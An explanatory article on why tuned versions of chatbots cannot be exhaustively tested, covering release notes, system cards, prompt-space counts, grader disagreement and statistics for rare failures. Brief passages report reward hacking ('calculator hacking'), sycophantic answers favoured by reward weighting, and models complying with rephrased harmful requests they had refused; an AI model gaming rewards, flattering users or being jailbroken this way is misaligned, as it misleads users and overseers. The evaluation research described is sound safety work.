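# Why a language model cannot be fully tested before release, and how labs justify announcements of tuned versions

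## What is a tuned version of a language model, and what is announced when one ships?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It produces the answers in a chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. AI labs, the companies that build these models, keep training them a little further after release to make their answers warmer, shorter, safer or more accurate. The result, called a tuned version, replaces the old model or is offered alongside it. A tune announcement is the public notice of a tuned version, with the lab's claims about what has changed. In late 2026 these announcements come every few weeks. OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free ChatGPT, at the end of October, as Infobae reported in *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026). In November it released a GPT-6.2 adapted to everyday chat, according to Mynavi News'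 *ChatGPTに「GPT-6.2」が登場。画像理解やWeb検索、複雑な指示への追従性を強化* (2026).

### From prompt to answer

A model handles text as tokens, which are common words or pieces of words. In English, a token is roughly three quarters of a word. The prompt is everything the model receives before it starts to answer. It is usually much longer than the user's last message because it includes the earlier conversation and any files or web pages the chatbot has fetched. It begins with the system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the operator, which might set a tone or specify when to call an image generator. In ChatGPT, the operator is OpenAI. When a developer builds an app on the API, the interface through which other programs call the model, the developer normally writes the system prompt. According to *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a context window (the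 limit on how much text it can take into account at once) of 1,050,000 tokens and can output up to 128,000 tokens, about the length of a novel.

The model uses the prompt to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one token at random, in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the step until the answer ends. So the same prompt can lead to different answers. Suppose that after "The capital of Australia is", a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 97% and "Sydney" 3%. Someone who asks once will very likely see the right city, but if a thousand people ask, about thirty will read that it is Sydney. Operators can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature, which shifts probability towards the most likely tokens, but chat products generally keep some of it. When a lab tunes a model, it therefore changes a huge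 collection of probabilities that no single answer reveals.

### How a lab makes a tuned version

Labs begin with a base model, which they train to predict the next token across an enormous collection of text. It can continue a news story or a recipe, but it has no particular habit of answering questions until it goes through post-training. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which OpenAI published after withdrawing a GPT-4o update that flattered users, describes how the company does this. OpenAI first trains the base model on example answers written by people or by existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers to a prompt, OpenAI scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely. OpenAI uses many of these scores, called reward signals, to measure correctness, helpfulness,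 safety, whether users like the answer, and whether it fits the Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave.

How much each score counts matters as much as which scores are included. OpenAI did not give its weights or its formula, but a weighted sum, the simplest way to combine scores, shows the effect. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. A frank answer scores 0.9 for correctness and 0.5 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If correctness carries 80% of the weight and approval the rest, the frank answer gets the higher total, 0.82 to 0.66. If correctness carries only 40%, the flattering answer does, 0.78 to 0.66, even though the individual scores are the same and nobody has told the model to flatter.

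To update a model that people already use, OpenAI's teams try many small adjustments to the training process, each on its own. They then combine these into one candidate, which the company evaluates for launch. An evaluation is a set of prompts or tasks with a rule for scoring the model's responses. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in this way between the model's arrival in ChatGPT in May 2024 and the time of the account.

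Whatever the teams learn from the separate trials, they cannot observe how the combined candidate behaves until they have made it. An update may also involve more retraining than the word suggests. OpenAI wrote that each update involves new post-training, and that post-training starts from a base model. This suggests that the company reruns much of that process rather than adjusting the previous version, though OpenAI does not say so outright. If it does rerun the process, an old habit survives only to the extent that the new training produces it again. Other labs may work differently.

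### Four ways for "the model" to change

If ChatGPT seems different to a user, the cause may be a new model, a tuned version, an edited system prompt, or a change in how OpenAI serves the model. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a running list of dated entries, contain examples of all four.

A new model usually comes with a new name. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking in ChatGPT on 5 March 2026. It brought the coding ability of GPT-5.3-Codex, a specialised model, into a general one.

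A tuned version often keeps the old name. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI changed GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT and the API to make its answers easier to read and to reduce excessive length and bullet points. Another update followed in June, so a complaint about "GPT-5.5 Instant" that summer could have referred to any of three models.

Editing the system prompt does not change the trained model. On 22 January 2026, OpenAI edited the system prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant to make it more conversational. On 10 February, it gave the same model a "more measured and grounded" tone, this time in both ChatGPT and the API. Because API developers normally write their own system prompts, the February change was probably to the model itself. A ChatGPT user would have noticed two shifts in tone but had no way to see that they had different causes. Prompt edits can be narrow. A May 2025 entry in an older copy of OpenAI's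 *Model Release Notes* describes a change to GPT-4o's instructions so that it would call the image generator when users asked for an image. Prompt edits are also quick. When OpenAI wanted to curb GPT-4o's flattery, it edited the system prompt the same night, whereas returning to the previous version took about 24 hours.

Serving covers everything else involved in running a model, such as the temperature setting, the choice of which model receives a given request, and how long a reasoning model thinks, meaning how much intermediate text it produces before it answers. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI shortened the thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking at two of its settings, because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. By mistake it also shortened the Extended setting, which people choose when depth and accuracy matter more than speed. Until OpenAI corrected this on 4 February, those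 users got less thinking per question from the same model under the same name.

Routing can alter even more, since it changes which model answers. By October 2025, OpenAI was sending the parts of conversations that showed acute distress to a different model. Since March 2026, it has switched paying users who hit their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking to the smaller GPT-5.4 mini.

Readers cannot always tell from an announcement which kind of change has happened. In OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, an entry of 16 October 2026 on updates to the "GPT-6 Pro model" lists, under one heading, faster responses, better use of tools, and several agents working on parts of a task in parallel. The better tool use might come from training and the speed from changes to how the model is served, while the parallel agents sound like software built around the model.

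### Snapshots and names that move

A snapshot is a fixed, dated version of a model that a developer can keep calling by name. Many other names are pointers to a version the lab chooses and can change without any action by the user. ChatGPT's menu has an option called "Latest", which has given users GPT-6.2 since November 2026, according to Mondo's *ChatGPT dobio novi AI model*. The API also has pointers. A request for "gpt-5.6" goes to the model gpt-5.6-sol, according to maxrave.dev's *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT as GPT-5.6 Luna access expands*, which cites OpenAI's documentation.

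A lab can also switch a model's name back to an earlier snapshot. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a snapshot of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it, without changing the model's name. OpenAI had meant the snapshot to improve the length of answers, but its automated monitoring detected a rise in content flags.

One name can even cover two models at the same time. When OpenAI released a tuned GPT-5.6 Sol for ordinary chat on 6 August 2026, it left the previous version running in ChatGPT Work and Codex, its coding product. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report for that release, labels the two versions "July" and "August". It also cautions that the scores for older models in its comparison tables come from the latest versions of those models, so they may differ slightly from the scores published at launch. The figure for GPT-5.5 Instant, for example, may not match its launch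 score, partly because the name now refers to a different model.

A developer who calls a snapshot avoids being moved to a tuned version without notice, but only while the lab keeps the old version available. Access to an old version is also temporary in ChatGPT, where Mondo reports that GPT-5.6 Sol will stay on the menu until 23 December 2026. After that, users there will no longer be able to ask it and its successor the same question.

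### Release notes, system cards and addenda

Labs tell users what has changed in a product through release notes, which are short, dated entries. In ChatGPT's notes, the entries on models appear alongside items about flashcards and payment methods in Vietnam, and most are a few lines long. Labs may also publish a blog post about a bigger tuning change, as OpenAI did for the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol with *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026).

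A system card is a much longer technical document, mainly about safety. OpenAI describes the original card for GPT-5.6 as a detailed report on its work to understand and reduce the model's safety risks before deployment. Such a card also contains evaluations of health answers and factual errors, but users will find little in it about whether the new version writes better letters.

An addendum updates a card to cover a later version of the model or a related model. OpenAI lists cards and addenda on its *Deployment safety* page, which in November 2026 included an addendum for the October update of GPT-6 Luna. Some addenda supplement the card of a model with a different name. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers GPT-6.1 Terra and has its own sections on health, factual errors and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals.

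An addendum can come out on the day of release or weeks later. OpenAI published the Terra addendum on 26 October 2026, the same day as the release note. On 3 October 2025, it updated GPT-5 Instant to respond better to people in distress. It did not publish the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) until 27 October, when users had been talking to the new version for more than three weeks. The addendum compares that version with the one of 15 August.

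System cards can also change after publication. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI revised the health scores in the GPT-6 Astra card because it had misconfigured the earlier evaluations. A change log at the top of the card records the correction. Anyone who quotes a figure from a card should therefore note the date they read it.

### What the announcements claim

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI described GPT-6.1 Sol in ChatGPT's release notes as better than its predecessor, GPT-6 Sol, at professional tasks, operating a computer and agentic coding, in which the model carries out many programming steps on its own. OpenAI gave no numbers for these capability claims, and the rest of the entry covers who gets the model and when. OpenAI does not explain in the entry how it made the model, so we can only guess from the name that it is a tuned version.

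The announcement also implies that OpenAI believes the new version has few or only minor regressions, which are things it does worse than the old version. A lab that offers a model as an improvement on its predecessor is inviting people to switch, and people who switch will assume that the new version still does acceptably what the old one did acceptably.

Longer announcements add other kinds of claim. In its August post on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI said that the model gave more focused answers with less unnecessary formatting, and that it had trained the model to avoid romantic roleplay with users it believes to be under 18. It also reported that, on an internal set of financial, medical and legal prompts, responses with at least one factual error were 68% less common than with GPT-5.5 Instant, the previous default for everyday chat. The post's title describes an improvement to GPT-5.6 Sol, but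 this figure does not compare the new version with the July version of that model. In the accompanying system card, OpenAI came close to saying outright that nothing had got worse. It reported that the new version performed comparably to its predecessor in every category of disallowed content it tested except gore and sexual material.

A lab needs to know different things to justify each of these claims. To claim that answers have become shorter, it needs their average length in conversations like the ones its users have, which it can get from a fair sample. To claim that answers have become more accurate, it needs a similar average and a reliable way to tell which answers are wrong. Safety claims are harder to justify because unsafe answers may be very rare and may turn up in situations that nobody at the lab thought to try. To know that nothing has got worse, the lab would need to check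 everything the old version did acceptably, and no list of that exists. Before release, the lab has only a finite number of answers, drawn at random from the new version, to prompts that someone chose, so it would have to know something more to justify its claims.

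## Why can nobody test every behaviour?

A lab cannot run a tuned version on every possible prompt and check every answer to find out whether it has got worse at anything. Even at a length of 20 tokens, or about 15 English words, there are far too many possible prompts, and people disagree about what a correct answer to many of them would look like.

### Counting the prompts

A language model reads and writes tokens from a fixed list called its vocabulary. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens for both models. Each token in a 20-token prompt can be any of these, so there are 201,088²⁰, or about 10¹⁰⁶, possible prompts of that length. By comparison, the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. A model with a different vocabulary would still have far too many possible prompts to test. *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026) lists vocabularies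 of 131,072 and 262,144 tokens, which would give about 10¹⁰² and 10¹⁰⁸ prompts.

Almost all of these prompts are gibberish, so a fairer count would include only text that somebody might write. Suppose about ten tokens could plausibly come next at each point. That leaves 10²⁰ prompts, and a lab running a million tests a second would need about 3 million years to try them all.

Ten choices per token is a rough guess. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured a similar quantity in text written by models, mainly Meta's Llama models. This "branching factor" is the effective number of plausible next tokens. In the most marked cases, it was about 12 at the start of an answer before post-training and 1.2 afterwards. What people type is probably closer to 12, since base models, which have not had post-training, learn to imitate human text. The exact number greatly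 affects how long testing takes. With five choices per token instead of ten, the lab would finish in three years, and with three choices it would finish in an hour. But even with three choices, longer prompts of 40 tokens would take nearly 400,000 years.

Real prompts are usually much longer than 40 tokens. Besides the system prompt and the earlier conversation, they may include the chatbot's memory, a set of notes it keeps about a user from one conversation to the next. Each of these multiplies the number of possible prompts. To try a single question with 100 system prompts, in 50 languages and with 1,000 different users' memories, a lab would need 5 million prompts. Tools add text that no lab can write in advance, because their results depend on the outside world. If a chatbot searches the web before it answers, for example, its prompt may include news published after the tests were run.

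Random sampling then gives each prompt many possible answers. If a tuned version had only 1.2 plausible tokens to choose from at each step, an answer of 100 tokens could still come out in about 80 million ways. The true total is probably lower, since Yang and colleagues found that the number of plausible tokens usually falls as an answer goes on. Most of the variants would differ only in phrasing, but a few may differ in substance, as "Canberra" and "Sydney" do.

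### How ordinary software testing copes

Programmers have always had this problem. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) gives the example of a device with 20 inputs, each with ten possible values. The device has 10²⁰ possible settings, the same as the number of plausible prompts in the count above. The paper describes two ways to greatly reduce the number of tests needed.

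One method is to divide the inputs into equivalence classes, groups whose members the tester expects the program to treat alike. For example, if a ticket machine charges half price to anyone under 16, a tester can try ages 8 and 40, then 15 and 16 to check the boundary, and assume that the machine charges all other ages correctly. The assumption is reasonable because a programmer wrote one rule for everyone under 16, and the tester can read it.

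The other is combinatorial testing, which works because most failures need only a few inputs to have particular values at the same time. A microwave oven might fail only when the power is on "High" and the timer is at 20 minutes. Testing every pair of settings will find that fault, whatever the other settings are. Kuhn and colleagues counted the conditions needed to trigger real failures. Of 109 recalls of medical devices that the records described well enough, 97% involved flaws that testing all pairs would have caught, and the most complex needed four conditions. In a web browser and a web server, more than 70% of failures needed one or two conditions, and none needed more than six. According to NIST's *Our Research Program*, no failure in thousands of reports has needed more than six.

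This saves a lot of work. Suppose the tester of the 20-input device covers every combination of values for any four inputs. There are 4,845 ways to pick four inputs out of 20 and 10,000 combinations of values for each pick, or 48,450,000 combinations in all. But each test sets all 20 inputs, so it covers 4,845 of these combinations at once. If no two tests covered the same combination, 10,000 tests would be enough, and Kuhn and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 would be enough in practice. At a million tests a second, that takes a fiftieth of a second instead of 3 million years.

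### Why prompts do not fit the method

Kuhn and colleagues say this result holds only if each input has a small number of distinct values and failures do not depend on complicated sequences of events. A prompt meets neither condition if each token counts as an input, because each position can hold any of some 200,000 tokens and their order carries much of the meaning. NIST advises testers to keep the number of values per input below about ten, because the number of tests grows steeply with it. Any four positions in a prompt can hold 201,088⁴ combinations of tokens, and each test covers only one of them. Covering them all at a million tests a second would take at least 50 million years, longer than it would take to run every plausible prompt of 20 tokens.

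Testers can do better by varying a few broad features of a prompt instead of its tokens. Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing*, tested whether GPT-3.5 Turbo, by then an old model, changed its answer to a multiple-choice question when the options were reordered. Four options have 24 possible orders, but six of those are enough to cover every relative order of any three options. The method worked because there were few options and the right answer was known. Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026), in *TestifAI*, used tests with one or two changes to an input to predict how well a model would handle three or four at once. On five image or text classification tasks, their overall estimate of robustness was off by less than 7%.

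A lab could similarly divide chatbot prompts by language, topic, length and the user's mood, and test every combination of a few of these. It would have to assume that one sad message in Spanish about money represents all others of that kind. The ticket machine's tester could look up the rule that made this assumption safe, but nobody has written such a rule for a language model. Researchers therefore have to run experiments to find out how much a model's response changes when they alter a prompt in ways that should make no difference.

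### Does one wording stand for another?

In 2023, Sclar and colleagues found that changing only the format of a prompt could move a model's score on some tasks by as much as 76 percentage points. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a smaller change in *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals*. Their prompts contained a few solved examples followed by a multiple-choice question, and they varied only the character between the examples, using 30 different ones such as a comma, "#" and "&". On MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge in 57 subjects, the gap between the best and the worst character was 18.3 points for a small Llama model and 29.4 for a small Gemma model from Google. GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with "?". Scores varied no less for a Llama model about nine times larger than the small one. By choosing the character, the researchers could put any of the models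 they compared in first place.

GPT-4o's low score is close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A question mark probably didn't remove that much knowledge, and some of the drop may come from how the answers were scored. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, found that scoring explains much of the sensitivity earlier researchers had reported. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 differently worded instruction templates. When they scored the answers by rigid rules, Gemma-2's accuracy on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one, the standard deviation fell to half a point.

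That is reassuring for anyone who only needs an average, but less so for single questions. People checked a sample of the answers by hand, and for 73% of the questions, all 12 templates led to the same verdict, right or wrong. For the other 27%, at least one change of template turned a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. On the hardest science benchmark, the verdict stayed the same for only 52% of questions. Hua and colleagues had switched off random sampling, so chance is unlikely to explain the differences.

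Recent studies of newer models have found similar results. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reports that rewording 262 prompts about moral choices produced no reliable shift in the average behaviour of four models, but cautions that other rewordings might. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) also reports that rephrasing requests without changing their meaning had small average effects, but it changed whether models complied with individual requests. Models complied with rephrased versions of harmful requests they had refused in the standard wording, and refused rephrased versions of some harmless requests they had answered before. A benchmark that uses one wording per request would miss these changes.

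So a lab can often test one wording in place of many when it estimates how often something happens, but not when it needs to know that something never happens, as it would to rule out every regression.

### No agreed correct answer

Even if a lab could run every prompt, it would still need a way to tell which answers were bad. Software testers call the expected result of a test its oracle, and NIST notes that testing normally requires one for every test. An oracle is easy to write for a question about the capital of Australia, but not for flattery. Suppose a user shares a weak poem, and the model praises the imagery before mentioning that the rhymes are forced. One grader, the person or model judging the response, might call this flattery because the imagery is poor, while another might call it tact. The lab has to define "too flattering" before it can count flattering answers, and a different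 definition would give a different rate for the same answers.

Labs have tried to settle such questions in writing, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, tested how well the Spec works as an oracle. They took a list of 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models express in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation", paired them at random, and had language models write requests in which the two values conflict. In one request, a user about to face the board wants a paragraph saying that moving to the cloud will definitely halve the company's IT costs, with no caveats. The researchers gave more than 300,000 such requests to 12 models from four companies. On more than 70,000 of them, most of the models differed substantially in which value they favoured.

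They then used three models, Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, as graders. Each grader received the whole Model Spec and judged whether responses from five OpenAI models complied with it. On the same 5,000 responses, Claude marked 48.1% as non-compliant, o3 35.5% and Gemini 36.5%. Each pair of graders agreed on 68% to 77% of the responses, but graders marking responses at random, at those rates, would agree on about half. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at the level of chance and 1 when graders always agree, was 0.42.

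How the graders' verdicts were combined mattered even more. In the cases where OpenAI's five models differed most from one another, all five broke the spec or came questionably close to breaking it 9.7% of the time if the graders decided by majority vote. If one grader's objection was enough, the figure was 49.4%, so a lab could truthfully report either number for the same answers.

Most of these disagreements arose because the graders read the spec differently. One user asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model supplied it. o3 rated the response acceptable because nothing in the curriculum was false, while Claude rated it inaccurate because it left out established science. Some of the spec's rules also conflict. When a request may be dangerous in most hands but useful to a researcher, refusing breaks the rule to assume good intentions, and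 helping breaks a safety rule. In other cases the spec was too coarse to tell good answers from poor ones. When a user in a dangerous situation asked how to build weapons for self-defence, every OpenAI model declined to explain how to make a gun. Only some suggested other ways to stay safe, but the graders passed them all.

Zhang and colleagues designed their requests to provoke conflicts, so graders would presumably agree more often about everyday ones. But the qualities labs announce, such as warmth or less flattery, are also matters of degree and taste. A lab can have a language model judge them without a written standard. In *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, Mughal and Bilal (2026) reviewed studies that use language models to check ordinary software, and found that just over half reach a verdict without a specification. The verdict then depends on what the grading model learned in training.

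A definition can only help with behaviour that somebody has thought of. OpenAI's researchers found a habit in GPT-5.1 that they named "calculator hacking". They classed it as a new form of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training in a way its trainers did not intend. Before anyone had described the habit, nobody could write a test specifically for it. Testers can read through answers and look for anything odd, but they will tend to miss behaviour that seems normal to them.

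### Testing what people actually do

A lab can estimate how a new version will behave in use without testing all 10²⁰ plausible prompts. People will never send a chatbot most of them. They ask for help with emails, homework and recipes, over and over, in slightly different words. The lab can draw a random sample of recent conversations and see how the new version responds. The accuracy of the estimate depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on how many prompts are possible, even if no prompt ever occurs twice. Similarly, a poll of a few thousand voters works about as well in a large country as in a small one.

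Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI argue in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that sampling real use turns the problem of coverage into two smaller ones: collecting enough conversations and having a sensitive enough way to spot bad answers. For common behaviour this largely works. If 5% of answers are too long, a modest sample will show it, provided the lab has decided what "too long" means. The number of possible prompts therefore does not excuse a lab from knowing how often its new version does something ordinary.

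Rare behaviour is harder to detect. When Williams and colleagues checked whether a new kind of misbehaviour had appeared in ChatGPT, the lowest rate they expected to detect was about 0.003%, or 3 responses in 100,000. At that rate, a chatbot that gives 100 million answers a day could show the behaviour 3,000 times daily.

Past conversations also cannot represent uses that do not exist yet. When a model becomes better at operating a computer, people start giving it tasks that nobody gave the older model. Some existing uses may be missing too. Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, API traffic and conversations with file attachments, among other things. They also had difficulty recreating tools whose results depend on the outside world.

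Some people deliberately look for prompts that make the model fail. Once they find one, they can use it thousands of times and share it. Such a prompt may not appear anywhere in last month's conversations, so labs also hire people and run programs to search for them before release, a practice called red teaming. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) points out that red teaming shows where and how a model fails, but not how likely the failure is. If a red team finds nothing, the lab has learnt only that those people did not succeed in the time they had.

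### How far can proof replace testing?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has some property for every input, rather than testing a sample of inputs. Engineers use it for software such as parts of aircraft controls. Researchers have also proved limited properties of small neural networks, for example that changing a given image by less than a certain amount will not change the label the network gives it.

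Nobody has come close to proving that a commercial chatbot never flatters its users. The models are far larger than those small networks, and a proof would need an exact definition of flattery, which is hard to give. On its page *Combinatorial Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, NIST assumes that formal verification "cannot be applied" to autonomous systems such as self-driving cars in changing environments. Engineers' guarantees mostly cover the ordinary code around a model. If that code cuts off every answer at 128,000 tokens, no answer will be longer, whatever the model computes.

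There is also a weaker kind of guarantee. Eshra and colleagues cite research that limits how often a model fails, with a stated level of confidence, on prompts drawn from a distribution the tester has specified. A tester might be able to say that a model very probably fails on fewer than 1% of prompts of a certain kind. The limit applies only to that kind of prompt.

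## How much can a finite number of tests show about rare behaviour?

A lab can estimate an upper limit on how often a model misbehaves, even if it cannot prove that the model never does. It draws prompts at random, checks the responses and counts the bad ones. The more responses it checks, the lower the limit. But behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 responses or less requires so many tests that researchers have looked for ways to learn more from each one.

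### What a clean run of tests allows

Suppose a fraction p of a new version's responses contain dangerous medical advice. A single test on a randomly drawn prompt misses the problem with probability 1 − p. If the tests are independent, n of them all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the lab sees it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 in 1,000, the chance of finding at least one case is 63% with 1,000 tests and 95% with 3,000. If p is 1 in 10,000, there is about a 90% chance that 1,000 tests will find none.

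Suppose a lab tests n responses and all of them are fine. The lab can then rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate p of bad responses that would make such a result less than 5% likely. The upper limit is the value of p for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3.0. Since ln(1 − p) is almost the same as −p when p is small, the limit is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

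By this rule, 1,000 clean tests are still consistent with a rate of up to 0.3%, or 3 million bad responses in a billion. A lab needs about 30 million clean tests to lower the limit to one in 10 million, and even that rate would produce 100 bad responses in a billion. If one of the 30 million test responses is bad, the limit rises by more than half, to about 4.7/n.

The rule gives an upper limit, not an estimate, so the true rate may be far lower or zero. Medical researchers use it when nobody in a drug trial has had a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns them not to conclude from zero cases that the drug does not cause the effect, and advises them to check how thoroughly the investigators looked for it. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* says the rule can make an unobserved effect seem more common than it is.

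The tests also have to be independent. If a lab writes 50 questions and rewords each one 20 times, it has 1,000 prompts, but rewordings of one question often get the same verdict. The 1,000 prompts may then provide little more evidence than the 50 original questions.

Estimating how often a behaviour occurs takes more tests than showing that its rate is below some limit. A lab that finds 10 cases in 10,000 responses can say only that the true rate probably lies between 0.05% and 0.18%. It needs around 100 cases to get within about 20% of the true rate. To show that it has halved the rate of a behaviour that used to occur once in 100,000 responses, it needs several million responses from each version.

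### The same problem in aircraft software

Engineers faced this problem when computers began to control aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli used the formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ to calculate the chance that a program fails at least once in n inputs, where p is its chance of failing on each input. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. A tester running one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see a failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years.

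Fixing bugs during testing does not shorten the wait enough. In one experimental program, removing six bugs brought the failure rate down to about 0.08% per input. Butler and Finelli extended the trend and found that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aircraft standard. Finding the last of these would take 340,000 years, because the bugs that remain late in testing hardly ever cause a failure.

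Littlewood and Strigini (1993) showed in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that if a program has run for a time t₀ without failing, and the tester began with no opinion about its reliability, the chance that it runs for a further time t without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000. If a lab counts responses instead of hours and finds no failures in a million, it should expect an even chance of finding none in the next million. After that test, a chatbot that gives 100 million answers a day would have about a 1% chance of getting through its first day without a failure.

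A lab may already have some confidence in a new update because it has updated its models many times without trouble. Littlewood and Strigini considered this kind of evidence too, and found it weaker than people tend to assume. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). By this formula, after ten good updates in a row, the next one has a 1 in 12 chance of going wrong.

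The old version's record over billions of responses, which the lab might also cite, is evidence about a tuned version only to the extent that the new training did not change the rest of its behaviour. Littlewood and Strigini noted that an attempt to fix one fault in a program can introduce another, and that running the repaired program for a long time seems to be the only way to be confident that this has not happened.

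Some of these limits have since changed. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) later pointed out in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that cheaper computers had made very long tests feasible. They also rejected the fixed numerical limits that others had attributed to them, since what testers can show depends on the system and their budget. Chatbots are cheap to test compared with aircraft. If a response costs a cent, 30 million cost $300,000, and a lab can run them in parallel. Littlewood and Strigini warned that, once tests are cheap, more of the doubt is about whether each result has been judged correctly. For a chatbot, a model has to do the judging, since nobody can read 30 million responses.

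### When the grader errs more often than the model

Suppose 10 out of 100,000 responses show some bad behaviour. A grading model detects 90% of bad responses (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. It will flag about 9 of the 10 bad responses and about 100 of the 99,990 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 12 will be correct.

If the new version never showed the behaviour, the lab would still expect about 100 flags. That number varies by about ten by chance, so a lab that counts 109 flags cannot tell whether the behaviour exists. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% is also optimistic for anything that requires judgement. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, each pair of grading models disagreed on at least 23% of responses.

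People can solve much of this problem by reading the 109 flagged responses, which is far less work than reading all 100,000, but they will not find the cases the grader missed. If the grader catches a share s of true cases (its sensitivity), a test detects the behaviour with probability p × s, and the upper limit from the rule of three becomes 3/(n × s). A sensitivity of 90% makes little difference, but at 30% the limit is more than three times as high. To measure the sensitivity, a lab would need many known examples, and it has few if the behaviour is rare, or none if it is new. The lab can write some itself, but invented examples may be easier for the grader to recognise than real ones.

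### Estimating the probability behind a pass

Passing a test does not show how likely the model was to fail. The software draws each token at random, so a model may respond safely to two prompts even if its chance of responding unsafely is 1 in 50 for one and 1 in a billion for the other. A lab would learn more from each prompt if it could measure those chances.

Wu and Hilton (2024) began this line of research for language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They asked how often a small model would choose a particular token when given a prompt of randomly drawn tokens. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion prompts, and they picked tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model, too few to expect the chosen token to appear even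 once by chance.

All four of their methods did better than random sampling. The most accurate ones searched for prompts that made the token more likely, then corrected the estimate for that biased choice of prompts. Many of the raw estimates were zero, which the scoring formula could not handle, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates to fit the true probabilities. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) objects that this adjustment requires the true probabilities, which a lab testing a real model does not have.

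In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, moved from single tokens to longer answers. They wanted to use a small evaluation to forecast how a model would behave over many more prompts. They gave each test prompt an "elicitation probability", the chance that a response to it shows a given behaviour. A lab can estimate this by sampling many responses. If the behaviour is writing one particular text, the lab can calculate the chance from the model's token probabilities.

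Most prompts have tiny elicitation probabilities, and much of the danger comes from the few with large ones. Jones and colleagues therefore looked at extreme quantiles, such as the level that only 1 prompt in 100, or 1 in 1,000, exceeds. If a released model will receive 100,000 prompts, the level that 1 in 100,000 exceeds is a reasonable forecast for the worst of them. An evaluation of 1,000 prompts is too small to measure that level, so they had to extrapolate.

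Jones and colleagues converted each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics often used to predict record floods, suggests that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts exceeding a given score should fall in a straight line as that score rises. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation and extended it to the number of prompts expected after release.

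Suppose, as an invented example, that 1 prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and 1 in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁴. With ten times as many prompts, the size of the exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. If the line holds, the exponent shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase, to about 2.7 and then 1.8. The lab could then forecast, without having seen a bad response, that the worst of 10,000 prompts would have about a 1 in 460 chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst of 100,000 about a 1 in 60 chance.

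### How good were the forecasts?

For their main tests, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 kinds of dangerous information. They fitted a line to the top ten scores from 100, 500 or 1,000 of the requests to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a baseline method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. A forecast that is too low gives a lab false confidence.

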